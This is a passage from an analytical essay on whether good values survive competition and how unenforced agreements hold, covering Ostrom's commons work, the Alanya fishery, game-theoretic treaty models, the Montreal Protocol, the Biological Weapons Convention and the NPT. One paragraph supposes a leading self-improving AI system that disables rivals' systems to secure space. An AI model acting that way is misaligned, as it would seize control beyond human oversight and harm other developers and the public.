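The philosopher Joe Carlsmith re-examined the argument in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He discussed what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can copy any strategy their rivals use. This is plausible when the rival also wants resources for some further purpose, as in the usual example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Wasting a galaxy would set back its goal as well as the Eudaimonians', so the two could agree not to waste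 any.

Locusts have no purpose beyond expansion. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy makes the next journey 1 per cent faster. The Locusts would gladly burn it, but the Eudaimonians would lose resources they wanted to use for welfare. If they copied the Locusts at every step, they would have none left. A treaty would not help either, because the Locusts do not want to stop.

Shulman's figure of one part in a trillion measures the weight of an instruction and leaves out this difference in willingness to burn fuel. For that, he relies on a separate argument that burning more soon stops being worthwhile. How much the Locusts would gain by continuing to burn fuel depends on how fast the probes already are. If both sides travel at nearly the speed of light, extra fuel can add very little speed.

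Carlsmith lists other possible disadvantages of having good values. Good agents may refuse to lie or exploit others, and they may have to protect frail biological humans. They may also spend resources to keep their values from drifting, while careless rivals do not. A commenter on the talk adds that a rush to launch probes would put anyone who wanted to stop and think first at a disadvantage.

He admits to choosing the rival to suit his argument. The strategy-stealing assumption fails if any conceivable value system has an edge, but competition may never produce that system. Still, he sees a gradual pressure toward the Locusts, as agents come to value power and growth for their own sake. He thinks the best futures probably require a lot of control over this kind of competition, and that prospect frightens him.

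### Defensive advantage

In the example, a defensive advantage means a low value of *k*. The sea gave the foragers of the Andaman Islands this kind of security, and some Andamanese still live as foragers. But their protection depended on the limits of other people's technology, which they could not control, and it weakened once navigation improved. A lineage that stops competing and starts using its resources for other things therefore has to be safe even from weapons that nobody has invented yet.

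Space may offer better protection, because an attacker has to bring its weapons across many light years while the defender can use the resources of a whole star system. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have isolated groups of galaxies from each other. No outsider could then attack a group, but rivals within it could still attack each other.

Until then, holdings would remain exposed, possibly for longer than the race lasted. A civilisation that feared attack could use up its resources quickly, but it would get less computation from them than a secure civilisation that could wait for the universe to cool. A given amount of energy supports more computation at lower temperatures.

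Carlsmith reports that people often tell him they are confident that defence would win in space, but he does not share their confidence. Nobody has fought such a war, so any estimate is a guess. The same commenter on his talk puts the chance that defence would win at perhaps 80 per cent, and estimates that unrestrained competition with Locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation.

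Even on Earth, it's hard to predict whether offence or defence will have the advantage. Assadi points out that a reliable defence against nuclear missiles could make conquest easier. If only one nuclear power had it, that power might be able to conquer the world with its own missiles. If every country had it, nuclear weapons would no longer deter anyone, and the country with the best conventional forces might conquer the rest.

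A defensive advantage also protects whoever settles space first, whatever their values. Suppose several developers build self-improving AI systems that all improve at the same rate. If one has a six-month lead and capability doubles every month, its system is 64 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is only about 1.4 times as capable, and two rivals who joined forces could probably hold it back. With the larger lead, it might disable its rivals' systems or stop them from launching probes. It would have to keep doing so until its own distant settlements were too well established to dislodge, which could take thousands or even millions of years. The defensive advantage in space would then protect a winner who had been decided before anyone left the solar system.

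### What today's costly practices show

Present-day societies seem to be a counterexample to competitive degradation, since they keep many practices that bring no obvious advantage. Assadi mentions restrictions on nuclear power, political constitutions, and features of the world religions that have lasted for centuries. Tomasik argues that most art, science and social custom has little effect on who survives. He calls the present an "age of spandrels", after the biological term for traits that arise as by-products.

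Hanson calls our era the "dream time". In *Dreamtime Drift* he recalls his earlier prediction that our distant descendants will resemble our distant ancestors, with slower growth, incomes nearer subsistence and behaviour better adapted to survival. He thinks people today are unusually prone to delusions that affect what they do. For instance, people in rich countries have fewer children, while exceptions such as the Hutterites, a communal Christian group, multiply much faster. In *Staying Like Foragers* he says our civilisation will probably fall, and descendants of strictly traditional Christian and Jewish groups, such as the Amish and the Haredim, may build its successors.

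Such a takeover could be quick by historical standards. If a group made up one person in 10,000 and grew two percentage points a year faster than everyone else, it would become the majority in about 460 years. But if an extra 2 per cent of its members left for the mainstream each year, its share of the population would not grow. So fast-growing groups need to keep their values stable as much as patient altruists do.

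The survival of practices that put a society at a disadvantage shows that selection can be weak for centuries. As Assadi argues, this is perhaps true only while economies grow and technology keeps changing. A few centuries is also too short to detect a small disadvantage. If a practice slowed a country's growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, after two hundred years the country would be about 18 per cent poorer than an otherwise identical rival. Ordinary luck could easily hide that difference, but the same gap in growth rates would be decisive over several thousand years.

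Weak selection does not keep values fixed either. Tomasik notes that human values change a great deal even now, when evolution puts little pressure on them. Some people welcome these changes as moral progress, while others are horrified by them.

### Would an evolved future be bad?

Hanson is less troubled than most by competition shaping the future. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he argues that evolution selects creatures that behave as if they valued having many descendants, and that with enough further selection our descendants, both artificial and biological, will consciously hold that value. He writes that he has long been used to the idea of weird descendants, though he grants that other people who care about the distant future must find it disturbing.

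He later revised part of this prediction. *More On Evolved Values* compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression. An agent might unconsciously want long-run evolutionary success while consciously professing values that others find more appealing.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes one such future in detail, a competitive society of uploads. Assadi cites responses by Scott Alexander and the economist Bryan Caplan as part of a debate over how good life in that society would be. He says futurist writers disagree about whether evolved futures would be good or bad.

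Carlsmith thinks even a Locust world might be less bleak than its name suggests. Its inhabitants would probably have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and outwit their rivals. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, they would be conscious too. Their world might also be as varied as an ecosystem, with new strategies constantly appearing. He is more doubtful about joy and kindness to the weak, since power does not seem to require either. If competition selects for power, anything only loosely connected with power is likely to disappear in the end. He thinks such a world could plausibly be "really, really bad", and that this is reason enough not to simply let competition run.

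Ending competition would not guarantee a better future. Tomasik, whose main concern is suffering, would be more hopeful about a future without Darwinian selection, but he notes that a unified civilisation might still run vast simulations of life as it evolved on Earth, or train its machines with something like pain. How much people should fear a future shaped by such selection depends on their values. Someone who cares mostly that conscious minds exist has less reason to fear it than someone who cares how the strong treat the weak.

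## When can independent parties keep an agreement that nobody enforces from above?

Parties who cannot rely on patience or strong defences can still try to agree on limits to competition. With no ruler to punish defection, the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it worthwhile to keep. The prisoner's dilemma, which seems to rule this out, assumes that the parties meet only once and cannot change the rules between them.

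### Hardin's two remedies

In his 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons, the ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known argument that such agreements fail. He imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole profit from it, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so the herders keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Ten years later, Hardin wrote that the only alternatives were private enterprise and socialism. He thought people in a crowded world must answer to a coercive force outside themselves, which he called Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes. His argument resembles the one for a singleton, but on a smaller scale.

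In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that both remedies work less well than their supporters assume. Take two herders who get 10 each if both hold back and 0 each if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he gets 11 and the other loses 1. An authority that always fines overgrazing 2 makes holding back the better choice. If the authority judges each herder correctly only 70 per cent of the time, however, the average fine is 1.4 for overgrazing and 0.6 for holding back. That difference of 0.8 is less than the 1 a herder gains by overgrazing, so both overgraze and each loses 1.4, whereas with no authority each would get 0. With a fine of 2, the authority must be right more than 75 per cent of the time to make holding back the better choice.

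Ostrom reports that when governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India took over forests that villages had managed, some agencies could not employ enough foresters to enforce their own rules, and badly paid foresters took bribes. Forests that had limited access became open to anyone. Dividing a resource into private plots can also fail. If rain falls on different parts of a pasture each year, one herder may have plenty of grass while another has none. In a fishery, the fish would swim from one plot to another.

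As an alternative, Ostrom suggests that two herders who share a pasture write their own contract and hire someone to enforce it. They know the pasture, they can watch each other, and neither has to accept terms that leave him worse off than before. She presents this as one solution among many, because herders can misjudge how many animals the land will support and their monitoring can fail.

### The fishing lottery at Alanya

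Alanya is a town on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. Fikret Berkes, who studied its fishery at first hand, describes it in a chapter of *Making the Commons Work*. In the 1950s only eight to ten people fished there, and whoever reached a site first could use it. Conflicts grew in the 1960s as more people took up fishing. They crowded the best sites and set their nets so close together that they cut off one another's fish. Ostrom adds that the disputes sometimes turned violent. The fishers began to experiment with a lottery in the late 1960s, according to Berkes, or the early 1970s, according to Ostrom. After more than ten years of trial and error they had settled on these rules:

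- Each September they list everyone in Alanya who has a fishing licence, whether or not they belong to the local cooperative.
- They list the usable sites by name, spaced so that a net at one does not block fish from the next.
- They meet in a coffeehouse and draw lots for starting sites.
- From September to January each boat moves one site east every day. From January to May, when the fish reverse their migration, it moves one site west.

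In 1983, 37 boats shared 34 sites, two of them excellent and five nearly as good. A crew that had worked through all the sites had three days to mend nets, fish with lines in deeper water or rest. By 1985, there were 40 boats and 37 sites, according to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*. The fishers could adjust to such changes because they drew up a new list every year.

The crew whose turn it is at an excellent site will arrive early and find any intruder, so the crews do not need to pay anyone to watch for cheating. Other crews support them because they want the same protection when their turn comes. Offenders face pressure in the coffeehouse and occasionally threats of violence. The organisers could threaten to strike an offender off the list, but as far as Berkes knew they never did so, and they privately admitted they had no legal power to.

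Kaivanto (2018) uses game theory to explain such lotteries as correlated equilibria, in which a random draw assigns each boat a site and no boat gains by ignoring the draw while the others follow it. Suppose two boats at the same site split its catch. A crew at a site worth 6 will not intrude on one worth 10, because it would get only 5, but a crew at a site worth 4 would gain by intruding. The draw is therefore self-enforcing only if the sites are similar enough in value. Otherwise the fishers also need the coffeehouse.

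Alanya's rules mainly settle who fishes where, and the lottery sets no limit on the total catch. FAO's *Strict access rules but no conservation* distinguishes rules that share out a scarce resource from rules that conserve it. Berkes saw no decline in catches by 1983 but did not have enough data to show the fishing was sustainable.

Geography also helped at Alanya, where the seabed falls away so steeply that trawlers stay out. At Bodrum, on the Aegean coast, trawlers overfished the stocks in the 1970s, and no organisation could speak for all six groups of fishers. The Bay of Izmir had about 1,850 registered fishers and was too crowded for any group to defend an area. At Taşucu, a cooperative chased illegal trawlers away with shotguns in 1970, but it lost control of its bay after 1983, when shrimp trawlers obtained permits to fish there. Sri Lankan fishers also had a rotation, but they could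 not enforce a rule against newcomers, and too many boats came to share the sites.

### What lasting arrangements have in common

Ostrom compared many such cases. Acheson (2011) lists common pastures in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines among those that lasted. She first looked for particular rules that led to success, but found too much variety. The cases included 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do. She therefore described more general regularities, which she called design principles. Her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), gives a revised list:

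1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people pay in proportion to what they receive.
3. Most of those affected can take part in changing the rules.
4. The people who monitor use, and the state of the resource, are users or answer to them.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
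7. The government recognises the users' right to make rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, several layers of organisation govern it.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies of these principles. Two-thirds of the studies found that lasting systems follow most of them and failed systems do not. This does not prove that the principles cause success, since people who already trust one another may find them easier to adopt.

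Experiments give more direct evidence. In one series that Ostrom describes, eight people could put tokens into a shared resource, and the group would earn the most by putting in 36 in total. Game theory predicted that they would put in 64, and they put in even more. When they could talk face to face, they often agreed on a better plan and kept to it, although nobody could enforce their promises. When they could fine one another but not talk, they spent so much on fines that they lost more than they gained. Groups that discussed the problem and chose their own system of fines earned 90 per cent of the maximum.

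In Colombia, researchers gave some villagers a limit on their use of a forest, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection. These villagers took more than villagers who had no limit but could talk to one another. *Learning from regulatory failure* (2024) found that only about a third of groups set up any enforcement after agreeing how to manage a shared resource. The groups that did scored a median of about 398 tokens, compared with 358 for the rest.

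### How repeated dealings change the payoffs

Fishers in a small town meet repeatedly, and this alone can make a promise credible. In the two-state payoff table, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both compete. A state that competes while the other holds back gets 5. Suppose the states face this choice every year, and let *d* be the weight each gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. A state has a low *d* if it is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last another year.

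Suppose each state holds back until the other competes, and then competes forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A state that keeps the agreement gets

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)

A state that breaks it gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, or

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The two states can keep the agreement if each values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. But they can also keep competing indefinitely, since neither gains by holding back alone. Repeated dealings make cooperation possible, but each state must still expect the other to cooperate.

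If a state can cheat unnoticed for *n* years, it gets 5 a year until the punishment starts. The condition becomes *dⁿ* ≥ 0.5, so five years of secrecy raise the threshold for *d* to about 0.87, and ten years raise it to 0.93. A state with a weight of 0.8 would keep the agreement if cheating were exposed after three years, but not if it took four. Better verification can therefore save an agreement without increasing the penalties.

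Ostrom and her colleagues found no case of a grim trigger in the field. The rule would be risky because one mistake could end cooperation forever. Milder punishments work almost as well. If the states compete for two years after a defection and then resume cooperation, the defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next two years. That deters a state with a weight of at least 0.62. With three years of punishment, the threshold is 0.54.

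### When one defection ends the game

All of this assumes that the others can punish a defector in a later round. A fisher who steals a good site gains one day's catch and still has to face the others in the coffeehouse. But a state that secretly built a decisive weapon might disarm its rivals and never face punishment. If it then got 5 every year, it would do better than the 3 it could get every year from restraint, however patient it was.

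Attempts to gain such an advantage may fail. Suppose an attempt brings 5 this year and has a probability *q* of securing 5 every year afterwards. Otherwise the rival finds out and both compete forever, for 1 a year. The condition for keeping the agreement is then

*d*(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5

A 25 per cent chance of success raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.67. At 50 per cent or more, no amount of patience is enough. The loser would get 0 every year, so even a state that preferred restraint might strike first if it suspected its rival of planning to. Anything that guarantees retaliation, such as weapons that survive a surprise attack, lowers *q* and makes an agreement easier to keep.

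### Why large treaties are hard to sustain

Punishment is harder to organise when there are many parties. If a hundred countries share the benefit of clean air and one pollutes, the others cannot withhold clean air from that country alone. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Scott Barrett (1994) modelled treaties that no third party can enforce. He found that when many countries share the resource, such treaties achieve little more than the countries would achieve without cooperating.

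In these models a treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, describes how a coalition rewards a country for joining by doing more and punishes it for leaving by doing less. To see why this incentive may be weak, suppose each of 100 countries can act to cut pollution. Acting costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. A country that acts alone loses 2.5, so without a treaty nobody acts. Each member of a treaty with *k* members gains *k* − 3.5, while an outsider gains *k* at no cost.

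| Members | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | Members do better to stop acting |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | Stable |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | A member gains by leaving, because it then gets 4 |
| 100 | 96.5 | None outside | A member gains by leaving, because it then gets 99 |

A member of the four-country treaty stays because the other three would stop acting if it left. A fifth country stays out because it gets 4 outside the treaty and would get only 1.5 by joining. The world therefore gains 386 (4 × 0.5 + 96 × 4), only 4 per cent of the 9,650 it could gain if every country acted.

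The 100 countries could try to stop defection with a grim trigger, which is a threat to end cooperation forever if any country defects. If they were sure to carry it out, a country would risk losing 96.5 a year to save 2.5 once, so almost any country would comply. But the threat is hard to believe because, after one country left, the other 99 would each still gain 95.5 a year by cooperating, so they would want to forgive the defection and carry on.

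Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that how many countries can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, and that full cooperation may fail among three countries or hold among 200. In the example, raising the cost of acting to 99.5 would make a treaty of all 100 countries stable, because if one left, the others would stop acting too. But each country would then gain only 0.5, which shows that a treaty can have many members because it achieves little.

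These results depend on how the members punish defection. Suppose that after a defection only three countries stop acting for a year, while the defector has to act again. Each of the three saves 3.5 and loses 3, so each gains by carrying out the threat. The defector gained 2.5 by cheating and now loses 3, which deters any country that values next year's payoff at least 0.83 times as much as this year's. In theory, this could keep all 100 countries in the agreement. But the 96 countries that did nothing wrong would also lose 3 each, and they could afford to pay the three to keep acting.

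*Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) notes that the consensus that stable coalitions are small rests on examples with particular formulas, and that changing the formulas can change the result. *Self-enforcing environmental agreements and international trade* (Eichner and Pethig) reports that a stable agreement in the basic model has at most three signatories if emissions stay positive. The stable group could be significantly larger when the model included trade in fuel and consumer goods and let the signatories move first.

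### Nordhaus's clubs

Polluting countries can enjoy the cleaner air a treaty produces without joining it, but members can deny them other benefits. The economist William Nordhaus proposed such an arrangement in "Climate Clubs" (2015). As *Earth stewardship* describes it, members would give one another trade benefits unavailable to outsiders, who could join by adopting climate-friendly policies. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, similarly threatened non-members with trade restrictions.

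In the 100-country example, a trade penalty can make joining worthwhile. Suppose each member's trade restrictions impose a loss of *p* on every outsider. With *m* members, an outsider gets *m* − *pm*. If it joined, it would get (*m* + 1) − 3.5. It therefore breaks even by joining when *m* = 2.5/*p*, and gains when the club is larger.

| Loss that each member imposes on an outsider | Members at which joining breaks even |
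|---|---|
| 0.02 | Never, since it would take 125 |
| 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 25 |
| 0.625 | 4 |

At a penalty of 0.05, the four-country treaty is still stable, because each outsider loses only 0.2 in trade. But a treaty of all 100 countries is now stable too, because a country that left would save 2.5 and lose 4.95 in trade. Once more than 50 countries have joined, the rest gain by joining. *Earth stewardship* makes the same general point, that a dilemma in which everyone is tempted to defect can become a problem of getting enough countries to act together.

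It may be hard to reach that point. Suppose that a member who penalises an outsider loses a fifth as much as the outsider does. If a club of four imposed a penalty of 0.625 on each of 96 outsiders, each member would lose 12 to protect a treaty that brings it only 0.5. Outsiders might also retaliate. A club of 90 could penalise the last ten with little loss to itself, but it would need the penalty less. A large importer has an advantage in imposing penalties, since foreign sellers may cut their prices to keep its business.

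The necessary penalty also rises with the cost of complying with the treaty. If acting cost 35 instead of 3.5, even in a club of 99, each member would have to impose a loss of about 0.34 on the last outsider, nearly fourteen times as much as before. The threat of losing trade works only against countries that value that trade, and a government that expected a decisive military advantage might accept the loss.

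Trade penalties on outsiders do not stop members from cheating in secret. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* cites work by Hovi and colleagues that divides enforcement into three tasks: getting countries to join with serious commitments, to remain and to comply. The paper proposes a scheme of refunds to members to achieve all three. Penalties are also politically difficult, and *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* observes that punishment is widely regarded as very hard to carry out in international agreements.

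### From villages to states

States resemble villagers in some of the ways that matter for cooperation. They deal with one another year after year, can negotiate their own rules, and can easily observe some of each other's conduct. Fewer than 200 states have near-universal recognition, a much smaller group than the fishers in the Bay of Izmir. A state can also start with a small penalty and increase it if a violation continues, as lasting village systems do.

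But villagers have governments above them. The fishers of Alanya gave signed copies of their list to the mayor and the rural police, and cited a national law on cooperatives to justify the lottery. The police probably had little to do, but they could step in if a quarrel escalated. Two of Ostrom's principles depend on such wider institutions, and her herders could hire an enforcer because their society had courts and arbitrators. Governments could also do harm, as at Taşucu, so the fishers needed one that would support their rules or at least leave them alone.

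International law only partly makes up for the lack of an enforcer. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* analyses a scheme in which each country promises to match a share of the others' cuts in emissions. It finds that these promises are merely "cheap talk" if countries are free to break them. By custom, treaties bind the states that sign them, but at most this makes a government more reluctant to break its word.

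States also have more ways to hide what they do. At Alanya, a fisher who cheated had to take a boat to a spot where the rightful user was about to arrive. Cheating in a laboratory or a weapons factory may have no such witness. Concealment is a problem even for fishing on the high seas, which lie outside any state's jurisdiction. The Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* reports that fisheries management has improved in recent decades through ideas close to Ostrom's, but that illegal and unreported fishing remains a serious problem on the high seas.

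The Alanya agreement also saved its members time they had wasted racing for sites and fighting over them, so they lost nothing to fishers in other towns by cooperating. Bostrom's protective countries, by contrast, could all keep an agreement and still lose ground to a faster-growing country that never joined. To prevent that, they would have to bring the outsider in, penalize it for staying out, or be able to defend themselves against it after it had grown richer.

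## How well have international agreements held back harmful competition?

Barrett's models suggest that treaties with many members usually achieve little. The main counterexample is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, and together they have almost stopped making the chemicals it first covered.

### The Montreal Protocol

Those chemicals include chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the ozone layer and destroy it, and that layer shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported in 1985 that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The damage is the same wherever the gas comes from, so each country had a reason to keep using a cheap and useful product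 while others gave it up. A country that stayed out could also take over the business of factories that closed elsewhere.

The negotiators restricted trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them, and later also had to stop exporting CFCs to them and stop buying their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. An outsider without its own CFC factories would run short, and one with factories would lose customers. As in Nordhaus's clubs, this penalty grew with each country that joined.

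Poorer countries had caused little of the damage and did not want to pay for new equipment. China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund, financed by richer countries, to cover the extra cost of switching. The fund has since provided more than 4 billion dollars. Poorer members also had until 2010 to stop nearly all CFC production, while richer members had to do so by 1996.

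According to the United Nations Environment Programme, members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. In 2022, the treaty's scientific advisers expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica if countries kept to the rules.

Cutting CFCs was an easier problem than most. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1987 that it would cost the United States about 21 billion dollars. Even if no other country did the same, the agency put the benefit to Americans at about 1.4 trillion dollars, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, cutting CFCs was the best choice for the United States whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. DuPont, the largest producer, was also developing substitutes that it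 could sell.

Some countries and companies still broke the rules. In the mid-1990s Russia, whose economy had collapsed, told the other members that it could not stop producing CFCs on time. They restricted its CFC exports, and donors paid it to close the factories that made them, which it did by the end of 2000.

A more serious violation came to light in 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to eastern China. The Chinese government closed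 illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen to about their pre-2013 level.

The cheating had gone on for about five years. It did limited damage because the ozone layer changes slowly and the extra gas was a small fraction of what the world once released. CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so scientists could detect it without permission from the country that released it. But they could trace it only because some monitoring stations were close to the source, and much of the world has none nearby.

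### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Almost every country belongs to it, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto the request.

A secret weapons programme could give the Soviet Union an advantage over rivals that held back. In the early 1970s its leaders set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian drug and vaccine business but worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had destroyed its stocks after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but without inspections it had no convincing way to prove this, and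 some of the Soviet scientists believed it was cheating too.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. In the earlier model of repeated dealings, if cheating could go undetected for 17 years, the weight a state must give to next year's payoff for compliance to be worthwhile would rise from 0.5 to 0.96, and few governments are that patient.

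From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over a system of inspections. The talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories without catching determined cheats. The point about cheats is hard to answer, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy its stocks before a visit and regrow them afterwards.

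Inspectors have done better with chemical weapons, which are harder to replace quickly. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all stockpiles declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria attacked a town with nerve gas in 2017, four years after it joined, so checking declared stocks was not enough for chemical weapons either.

It is hard to know how much the Biological Weapons Convention has achieved, because nobody can count the programmes that governments would have started without it. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. A state that wants them has to hide its work, which makes it harder to test the weapons and train troops to use them. However, the Soviet Union hid a very large programme.

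### The case for a world state after 1945

After the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, many prominent people concluded that agreements between independent states could not prevent nuclear war. Albert Einstein called for a world government that year. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century humanity would be extinct, would have fallen back into barbarism after losing most of its population, or would live under a single government with a monopoly on all the major weapons.

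The United States proposed a limited step in this direction in 1946. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal had designed an international agency that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with uranium mines, so that inspectors would not have to judge whether a country's own reactors were peaceful. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added that violators should be punished and that no country should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

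The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and discuss controls later, and it refused to give up its veto. Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their territory to inspectors and abandon their own bomb project while the Americans kept a monopoly and could find reasons to delay. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed without being able to check whether the Soviets were still building a bomb. Both sides faced a commitment problem, because neither could guarantee that it would do its part later. The talks had failed by 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

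Baruch's agency would have bound every country but controlled only one technology, so it would have been far from a world state. The plan's failure suggests that rivals may be unable to create even a limited higher authority, for the same reasons they want one. It also meant that rival states entered the nuclear age without such an authority, so the decades since then are a test of Russell's prediction.

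### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that one of his successors in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today. A state that builds a bomb is better protected and has more influence over its neighbours, but if the neighbours build bombs too, they may all have paid for arsenals without becoming any safer. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return they gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

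Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check for secret diversion of uranium and plutonium, partly by a form of bookkeeping. For each plant, they calculate

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

A positive result may mean that someone has diverted material, or only that the measurements were slightly wrong. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a large plant recovers 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for roughly ten bombs. So inspectors also use seals, cameras and frequent samples.

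Inspections of declared sites don't reveal a plant that a government never declares. In the 1980s Iraq worked secretly on enriching uranium while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its declared sites. After this programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but members can decline to sign it.

Four states have nuclear weapons besides the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

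The treaty does not explain the whole difference between 25 and nine. Kennedy gave 25 as a possibility, and some of the states that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one. The United States also discouraged the spread of nuclear weapons by promising to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and by pressing South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons programmes. In addition, states that did not want the bomb had the least reason to stay out of the treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 statistical study and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

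North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, so verification worked. But a member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving, suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and left in 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

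Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks, they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". The last draft included a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which diplomats said the American delegation insisted on keeping. Iran rejected the statement and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards.

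Review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) need unanimous approval to adopt a final document, and members last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these meetings should not focus on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them. The need for unanimity also weakened the 2026 draft. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had removed any expression of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme and a direct call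 for new talks between the United States and Russia.

The treaty and its inspections continue without a final document. The attacks on Iran may do more lasting harm. Other governments could conclude that accepting inspectors did not protect Iran, whereas North Korea, which expelled them and built a bomb, has not been attacked. But the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, so they could instead conclude that getting close to a bomb invites an attack.

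### US–Russian arms limits

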